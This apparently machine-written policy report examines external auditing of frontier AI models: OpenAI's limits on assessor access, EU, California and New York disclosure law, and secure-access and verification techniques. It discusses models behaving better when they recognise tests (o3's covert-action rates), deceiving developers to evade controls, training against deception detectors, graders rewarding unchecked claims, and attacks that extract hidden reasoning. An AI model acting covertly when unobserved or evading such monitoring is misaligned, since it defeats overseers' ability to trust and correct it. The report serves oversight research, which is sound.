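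Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a grader used to give the coding agent credit for unchecked claims about tests, Apollo might establish this from the reward records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or half-remembered remarks, but it also lets the company keep some true ones out of the report.

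Companies have real reasons for wanting such controls. CNA reports that companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might accidentally pass on know-how, and that details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker. OpenAI says it wrote its rules with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

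Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have the final say on so much of what assessors examine if the investigation were truly independent. It objects that OpenAI can approve individual team members in many cases, choose which employees the assessors speak to, and set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi considers the four assessments worthwhile but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

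Much of the criticism concerns contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment.

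If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report a problem confidentially through Apollo.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was that they improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. They argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary, and says nobody had a good answer.

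The three know how OpenAI works with outsiders, but they are in dispute with the company. The dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could make other employees more reluctant to speak to an assessor.

OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This may well be true, but the promise was access like an employee's, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

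Apollo's terms for redaction seem workable. If OpenAI removed a reward rule from the published report, readers could not check Apollo's interpretation of it, but they would know that evidence was missing and how much Apollo thought it mattered. They would rely on Apollo's judgement instead of OpenAI's, which is the usual purpose of an audit. The restrictions on staff contact are harder to justify because they limit what Apollo itself can learn.

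### Access equal to an employee's

Apollo wants external evaluators to have the same access as employees, including any data, logs and documents they need, even those the developer would prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it for that test.

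An evaluator may not know what to ask for, so a developer can answer every request honestly and still leave the evaluator with incomplete information. An employee can search the code, notice an unfamiliar folder or ask a colleague what a project name means. The Hugging Face investigators needed a third visit to discover that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name.

But a careful company gives each employee only the access their job requires, so "employee-like access" could mean a great deal or very little. In a more precise proposal from October, which Mother Jones quotes, METR asks for access to infrastructure and code, including training code, comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions". Under this definition, an evaluator studying rewards would be entitled to the reward code, but not to customer records or unrelated product plans.

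The risk of leaks is a weaker argument against this version of parity than against unlimited access. In the summer pilot, OpenAI kept its devices on the premises and had the researchers escorted, and the researchers still found serious faults. An evaluator could still remember a valuable training method despite these precautions. A developer could reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to wait before working for a competitor, similar to the waiting period Brundage and colleagues propose.

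OpenAI's pilot with Apollo appears to fall short even of METR's definition. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI considered the work limited to "one part of one model's training". According to the same article, Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not reach a definite result. An employee studying whether training encourages subversion would presumably want to compare several stages of training and several models.

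### How much certainty more access buys

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access in simulated audits. Across three tasks, they varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the probe that analysed the results.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap in how a small classifier treated two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can measure without looking inside the classifier.

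In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. When it saw the model's raw score and all the internal layers, it averaged about 0.7. Internal access therefore mattered most when the auditor could not trust the developer's answers, which may also be when developers are least willing to grant it.

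The third task was to detect lies in four open-weight language models. The approximate scores were:

| Example replies available to the auditor | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The layer closest to the output gave nearly all the benefit by itself, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. An auditor with one layer and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no layers. The trade-off between access and examples varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but 0.08 for Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little for another.

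The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure, the probes scored close to chance for two of the models, and deeper access made their scores slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to the training lies. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception may therefore gain little from seeing activations without examples of similar deception.

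These results come from small classifiers and prepared examples of lying, and Goyal and colleagues note that better methods could achieve more with the same resources. They did not vary access to training records, code or staff, and most of the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics is about that access. The results can therefore support demands for access to one layer of activations much better than demands for access to Slack.

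For Apollo's assessment, the way OpenAI selects the evidence may matter more than its depth. One of the claims Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt, the highest rate q that remains plausible at the usual 95% level comes from

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer finds no attempts in 30,000 sessions, the true rate is probably below one attempt in 10,000 sessions. If the reviewer recognises only half of all attempts, that limit doubles to one in 5,000. Both figures assume that Apollo draws the sessions at random from all internal use. If OpenAI chose the sessions instead, the calculation would put no limit on the rate in the others.

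## What laws require developers to disclose

Apollo, METR and the other assessors see only what their contracts with OpenAI allow. A law can require a developer to give outsiders information it would rather keep private. The law's effect depends on what information it covers, who receives it, and what the developer risks by refusing or lying. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both training information and internal states, but treats them very differently.

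### Documents for authorities, customers and the public

The Act calls a large model with many uses a *general-purpose AI model* and its developer the *provider*. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers have to write:

- *technical documentation* on the model, including how they trained and tested it and what the tests found, which they hand over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
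- *information for downstream providers*, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- *a summary of the training content* for the public, on a template from the AI Office.

Annex XI to the Act requires the technical documentation to include, among other things, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, the computing power used, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The last requirement is close to a requirement to disclose the reward rule, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not cover. However, a provider might address it in one sentence, and only officials would read that sentence.

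The public summary is much less precise. Developers use a template that gives the amount of text in broad brackets. The highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is what Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion would fall in the same bracket, so outsiders can't use the answer to work out the number of weights.

Downstream providers are entitled to more information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the model's architecture, its number of parameters (weights), the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected that data. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model should receive facts that many developers refuse to publish, although the model's provider may invoke trade secrets. The programmer's employer, which only uses the finished agent, has no such right.

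A downstream provider that doesn't get this information can complain through a channel that the European Commission has set up, but it may hesitate to do so. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, points out that the upstream provider could respond with worse access or higher prices, and recommends keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

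Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. They must still publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

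### What the Code of Practice adds

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets out further duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains in detail how to do this.

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" and describes this as a strong incentive. But Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow official European standards. Until such a standard exists, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that uses neither has to convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

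Signatories to the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. It covers risks, the model's behaviour and external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also keep, for at least ten years, a detailed description of the architecture and tests. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

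The Code also covers models' internal states. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model receive, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, chains of thought and *logits* (the scores from which the model computes token probabilities), along with the version with the fewest safeguards. They also receive the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results where appropriate. An evaluator with this access could train a probe and check whether the probe's training examples overlapped with the model's.

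Readers of the Code disagree about who these teams are. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats the list in Appendix 3.4 as applying to in-house evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reads the list together with Appendix 3.5 and concludes that it also covers external evaluators. The wording supports the institute's reading, because Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", subject to security rules such as background checks.

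The phrase "as appropriate" gives companies far more discretion. The Code defines it as whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues believe "best practice" corresponds to black-box access, which excludes activations. A company relying on best practice could therefore argue that letting evaluators query the model and read its chain of thought is enough.

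The Code's norm of 20 business days is similarly flexible, since the Code gives it as an example of enough time for most evaluations. OpenAI has signed the Code, yet Apollo had only two days with GPT-6 Astra's visible chain of thought. This is not necessarily a breach, because the period is only an example and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer.

Signatories can also release a model without an external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full process, or if they couldn't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

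### Reporting incidents in Europe

Under the Code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

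The first report describes the events, the harm and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow in updates at least every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

The Code doesn't list activations or rewards among these factors, though the list is not exhaustive. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's database, the company could report the instructions, the agent's commands and the missing permission check without saying whether training had rewarded such deletions, so the AI Office would have to ask for that information.

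### The Commission's power to look inside a model

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). This could include reward code or records of how often graders saw the chain of thought.

According to its *Article 92* page, the European Commission can examine the model itself if information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office has to consult a board of member states first. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal testing and safeguards.

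Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. In July 2026 the Commission set out what this access can include in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may cover the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also be allowed to inspect and modify the "system state" while they interact with the model. The access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees.

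The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term plausibly includes activations. Permission to modify activations would allow steering experiments like those on Mythos Preview. A narrower reading would make little difference to evaluators with the weights, because they could compute the activations themselves. The Commission can therefore demand the employee-level access that OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate for and only partly received.

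The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logs that would track the evaluation. A provider that could see which tests the evaluators ran might adapt the model to pass them.

Uuk had commented on the draft in April, and the final text contains two of the safeguards he found missing. Independent experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the regulation still leaves the length of an evaluation to each decision, and it still limits emergency measures, such as keeping a model off the market, to the period before formal proceedings begin. Uuk considers that limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models may take a long time.

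He also objected that the draft did not address publishing evaluation results. A secret evaluation, however thorough, gives customers and other researchers no new evidence about a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. The regulation on evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A separate set of amendments, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but not for general-purpose models.

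The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The maximum fine is the same whether a provider breaks its duties, refuses the Commission access or gives it misleading information, so a company can't lower that maximum by hiding evidence. It might still prefer a single fine to handing over its most valuable secrets. Uuk argues that repeated penalties would put more pressure on such a company, but he found no procedure for imposing them in either the Act or the draft.

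The Commission also needs to learn of possible breaches before it can look into them. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. The Code encourages signatories to tell workers about these protections every year and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI to the public, including small ones, to post a summary of the datasets used to train each system. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers don't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data, so the summary would not have helped an auditor of the student model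 with a preference for owls. The act sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement falls to more general consumer law.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they release one, they have to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

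- They publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- Their transparency reports summarise the risk assessments for the model and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally.

A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing report or a failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty is 3%.

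SB 53's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, may also leave out more models than California's legislators expected. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If he counted all the operations covered by SB 53, including those for reinforcement learning, the law doesn't require transparency reports for these models.

SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also report losing control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury.

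The EU Code would probably require a developer to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether SB 53 would. Nobody was injured, so the developer would have to decide whether the agents had deceived it and whether the deception showed a higher catastrophic risk. It might need the agents' chain of thought to answer either question. A developer that doesn't keep the chain of thought, or never reads it, may not realise it has something to report.

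The public would not see these reports either way. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

SB 53 also protects employees who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI safety researcher who cannot speak confidentially to Apollo could use this route instead. But the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who remembers that a grader gave credit for claims about tests without checking them would probably not qualify, and the report might not concern a catastrophic risk.

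New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and like that law it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 auditing laws concern audits, which could reveal more than a duty to publish documents. What an audit could reveal about a model's internal states depends mainly on whether the auditor may run the model or only read the company's files. The FRONTIER Act is a proposal, and the White House accord with technology companies is voluntary, so neither gives outsiders a right to information.

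### Why laws ask mainly for documents

The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Training information | Internal state or raw reasoning | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Methods, data, compute, architecture, test results | None | Authorities on request; part to downstream providers; data summary to the public | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
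| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Anything needed to assess compliance, including source code | Weights and system state, if the Commission requests them | Commission and its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Architecture, tests, relevant training data | Activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, "as appropriate" | Evaluators; reports to the AI Office | None of its own |
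| California AB 2013 | Summary of datasets | None | Public | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | None | Public; state authorities | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | None | Public; state authorities | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers' routine legal duties are to produce documents. Only the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and the European Commission's power to investigate extend to a model's internal states. The documents often contain little about training. Those produced under California's SB 53 mostly describe risks and procedures, which would not show what behavior a reward rule had encouraged. Developers have to give detailed training records only to European authorities, and only on request.

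One practical reason to require documents rather than readings of a model's activations is that a company can write a document once, file it and keep it for ten years. An official can check that no required part is missing, and a court can punish the company for a false statement. A reading of activations depends on which input, layer and tool are chosen, and on how someone interprets the numbers. Two honest companies could make different choices and report results that nobody can compare.

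Legislators first heard demands for transparency from copyright holders, customers and researchers who wanted to know about data and design. Wan and colleagues note that the EU drew on the first Transparency Index for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. That Index mostly covered how companies built and distributed their models. The Act also predates natural language autoencoders by two years.

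### Should the law require access to internal states?

Apollo Research argues for such access because of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a regulator that can only send prompts and read answers may approve a model that behaves worse in use. Apollo's experiment with o3 found an effect that ordinary questioning could not have revealed. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and in a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

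That experiment needed control over the chain of thought, but not access to activations. Apollo also wants activations because models may recognise a test without writing about it, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Apollo proposes that evaluators receive activations by default when there is reason to suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming or recognises the test. If a company uses steering in its own tests, external evaluators should get an equivalent tool unless the company can show they don't need it. Governments could write these conditions into guidelines on the Code or into their own contracts for AI systems.

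Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from such rules. Its claim that signals in the activations are harder to train away than outputs also seems too strong. That may be true of ordinary safety training but not of training directly against a detector, so evaluators would still need the training records.

Companies have reasons to resist giving evaluators access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can help an evaluator work out a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. Supervising visitors and building secure interfaces also takes staff time, and small developers have the least to spare. These risks and demands on staff depend on how much access the law requires. Goyal and colleagues found that a single layer gave nearly all the benefit in their lie-detection task, so a narrow right of access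 might be enough for some audits.

The tools' unreliability is a bigger obstacle. In AuditBench, several tools that performed well on their own didn't make the investigator more successful, and Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. A law that required every company to publish a deception score from its model's activations would therefore produce precise-looking numbers that mean little. It would also give companies a reason to train models to score well, which could make the detector useless for everyone.

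These objections weaken the case for routinely publishing internal readings more than the case for giving qualified evaluators a right of access, because evaluators can choose their own tools and replace the ones that fail. The Commission already has such a right, but only under the conditions in Article 92, and its staff and experts can examine only a limited number of models. For independent evaluators, the simplest improvement would be to specify when the Code's "as appropriate" includes activations. They would also need records of any training that used the chain of thought or internal readings as a reward. Neither the Code nor Annex XI names those records, although a company could provide them without giving anyone access to the model.

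## Protecting secrets and checking that disclosures are true

Records of how a developer used the chain of thought in training could help a competitor, so the developer needs some assurance that an evaluator won't leak them. The evaluator also needs assurance that the records are complete and true. Confidentiality rules help only with leaks, since a developer could follow all of them and still hand over falsified records.

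### What training records and internal values can give away

A reward rule or a recipe for mixing data can fit on a page, but it may have taken years of expensive experiments that a rival who reads it can skip. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Training data is also sensitive because much of it belongs to other people. It can include users' conversations containing personal details, and licensed text that the developer has no right to pass on.

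Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe the Google case. They wrote for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies, and had Google's support. They rated how much each kind of access would help someone cause various kinds of harm. These are some of the ratings:

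| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the method | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | Low |
| Read weights and activations | High | Medium | High |
| Change weights or activations | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| See training data and methods | Not applicable | High | High |
| See test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |

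A "high" rating means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

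Values from a running model can also reveal its design. One fact that companies may want to hide is the *hidden dimension*, d, which is how many activations each layer produces for a token. A model computes its scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying the last layer's activations h by a fixed table of weights W:

z = Wh

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 8,000, each list z contains 100,000 scores, but only 8,000 numbers determine all of them. For example, suppose a tiny model has three tokens and two activations, and the third score is always the sum of the other two. Its lists might be (2, 5, 7), (1, 3, 4) and (4, −1, 3). Anyone who notices the pattern can infer that d is 2, because two numbers are enough to produce all three scores. To find the hidden dimension of a large model, someone collects lists of scores for different prompts until every new list is a weighted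 sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point is d.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues exploited this relationship in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A provider can make the calculation harder by returning only the few highest scores or rounding them, but this also gives honest evaluators less detail.

### Copying a model through its reasoning text

A rival may not need a model's weights or training method if it can train its own model on the first model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. Distillation is common and often legitimate. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, covers people who distill OpenAI's models without permission. Reasoning text is especially valuable to them because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI also warns that a copy could acquire the original's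 dangerous skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks, without its safeguards.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks from six different models, which adapted to the target model's responses. They recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

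These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they cover only the attacks that its automated attackers found. Even at a low success rate, some reasoning can leak if attackers try often enough. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users in July 2026. If each request had a 0.2% chance of success and OpenAI blocked nobody, about 32 would succeed; at 54%, more than 8,600 would. OpenAI said the real requests had not necessarily worked. It does block people, and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

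OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, to the July campaign. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 came from distillation. Outside researchers found that K3's answers to some prompts were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, they cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Establishing it would probably require Moonshot's training records.

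OpenAI's evidence that a model's exact reasoning is worth stealing is mixed. It trained two copies of a student model on another model's work, giving one the exact reasoning and the other the summaries that users normally see. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after initial fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack skills, according to OKDIARIO.

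### Secrecy as a shield from scrutiny

Companies can also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. A training record might show that a company used data without permission, or rewarded a behaviour it now calls an accident. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that companies justify restrictions on their models as safety measures while quietly shifting responsibility to users. They work for Gensyn, which aims to make training open to inspection, so they have a stake in this argument. But Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, report that access policies vary widely between major developers, and that some allow outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Differences in the risk of theft probably don't explain all of that variation.

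One way to judge a company's claim that material must stay secret is to ask whether it would show the material to a qualified evaluator under strict controls. OpenAI's extraction figures are a good reason not to send raw reasoning to millions of anonymous accounts, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from two vetted researchers in a locked room. Fear of copying does not sufficiently explain a company's refusal to allow even that.

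### How limited access works

An evaluator can send a program to run on the developer's servers, where the model stays. The program might record activations, train a probe on them and return only the probe's accuracy. This form of de facto white-box access mainly protects the weights. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so if the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take about five and a half years. The same limit doesn't protect a two-page reward rule, because the whole rule would fit within one day's output.

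This arrangement takes engineering time from the developer and makes the evaluator somewhat less independent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review the pattern of queries. This can catch an attempt to copy the model, but it also shows the developer what the evaluator is testing. The European Commission can avoid that risk by ordering providers to switch off such logs. The evaluator also can't tell whether the program ran on the right model.

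A supervised room is more practical for code, documents and raw transcripts, which are hard to protect once they leave the company. Evaluators work at the developer's offices on devices that never leave the building. They can still remember a short secret, and the developer has to provide escorts and equipment. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. A 2026 pilot at OpenAI, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood, showed that it can work on a small scale.

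A *secure enclave* protects both sides' secrets at once. It is an area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted, even from the owner of the computer. In an audit, it could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program. The processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
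3. Both sides check the signature, so they know that nobody has changed the program.
4. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the test questions.
5. The program runs, and only the agreed output leaves the enclave.

When an evaluator tests a model inside an enclave, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. But both have to trust the chip manufacturer, and the model has to run on hardware that supports enclaves. An attacker may still learn something from outside the enclave, for example by timing a calculation. The evaluator also has to plan the whole analysis beforehand, which makes it hard to follow up an unexpected result.

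Training data needs a different kind of protection, because an evaluator may want to question it without reading it. The developer can approve each query and return only totals, but totals can still expose individuals. If one query counts every conversation about a rare disease and another leaves out those from one small town, the difference may identify a patient. Hurel and colleagues therefore list *differential privacy* among their technical controls. It adds random noise to each answer so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible answers,

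P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%. A count would then typically be wrong by about 10. That error hardly matters if the evaluator wants to know whether the data contains 3 million documents about biology or 30 million, but it hides whether one particular document is in the data. The values of ε add up over repeated queries, so the developer also has to limit the number of queries an evaluator can make.

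Contracts can restrict how evaluators use what they remember, and they cost much less than an enclave. They can require evaluators to delete data, report breaches and avoid competing work for a time. But contracts work by threatening punishment, and a lawsuit cannot recover model weights once they have been shared on BitTorrent. Contracts can also give the developer control over what the public reads, as in the disputes over redaction at OpenAI.

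Hurel and colleagues recommend combining technical, procedural and contractual measures. They also point out that some ordinary security problems make every kind of access more dangerous. A stolen evaluator password, or an account left open after the project ends, can compromise even a carefully secured system. Setting accounts to expire automatically hardly hinders the evaluation.

### Fixing a claim in place

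None of these controls shows that the developer supplied the right data or model. A useful first step is to prevent the developer from swapping either one later without detection. A *hash function* turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. If a developer publishes the hashes of its weights and its data list before an audit, anyone can later check whether a file is the one it committed to.

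A developer can also combine the hashes of individual documents into one, then prove that a document was in the committed dataset without revealing the others. But the combined hash doesn't show whether the list of documents is complete. Someone has to examine the training itself to find out whether the listed data produced the model.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

In *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. An auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, θ₁ and θ₂, starts from θ₁, and repeats the training with the recorded data. The result θ₂′ should be close to the saved checkpoint:

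|θ₂′ − θ₂| ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because repeating ordinary training doesn't give exactly the same result. But a developer could cheat by making a small undisclosed change that stays within δ.

Spot checks work much better against widespread fraud than against a single false entry. If a share q of the intervals between checkpoints is false and the auditor repeats m of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false interval is about

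1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With 50 checks, this is 99.5% if one interval in ten is false, but only about 5% if one in a thousand is.

*Proof-of-training-data*, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, adds a test based on memorisation. A model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the developer says it used a certain batch between two checkpoints, the model's loss on that batch should fall noticeably more than its loss on similar text it has not yet seen. This can expose a developer that lists an impressive safety dataset but never used it. The test takes far less computation than repeating the training, because the auditor only has to run the checkpoints on some text. But it works only on text the auditor has, so it can't directly identify a dataset the developer withheld.

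Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only probabilistic evidence. A few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and their effect on the weights may be too small to detect with a test that allows for error.

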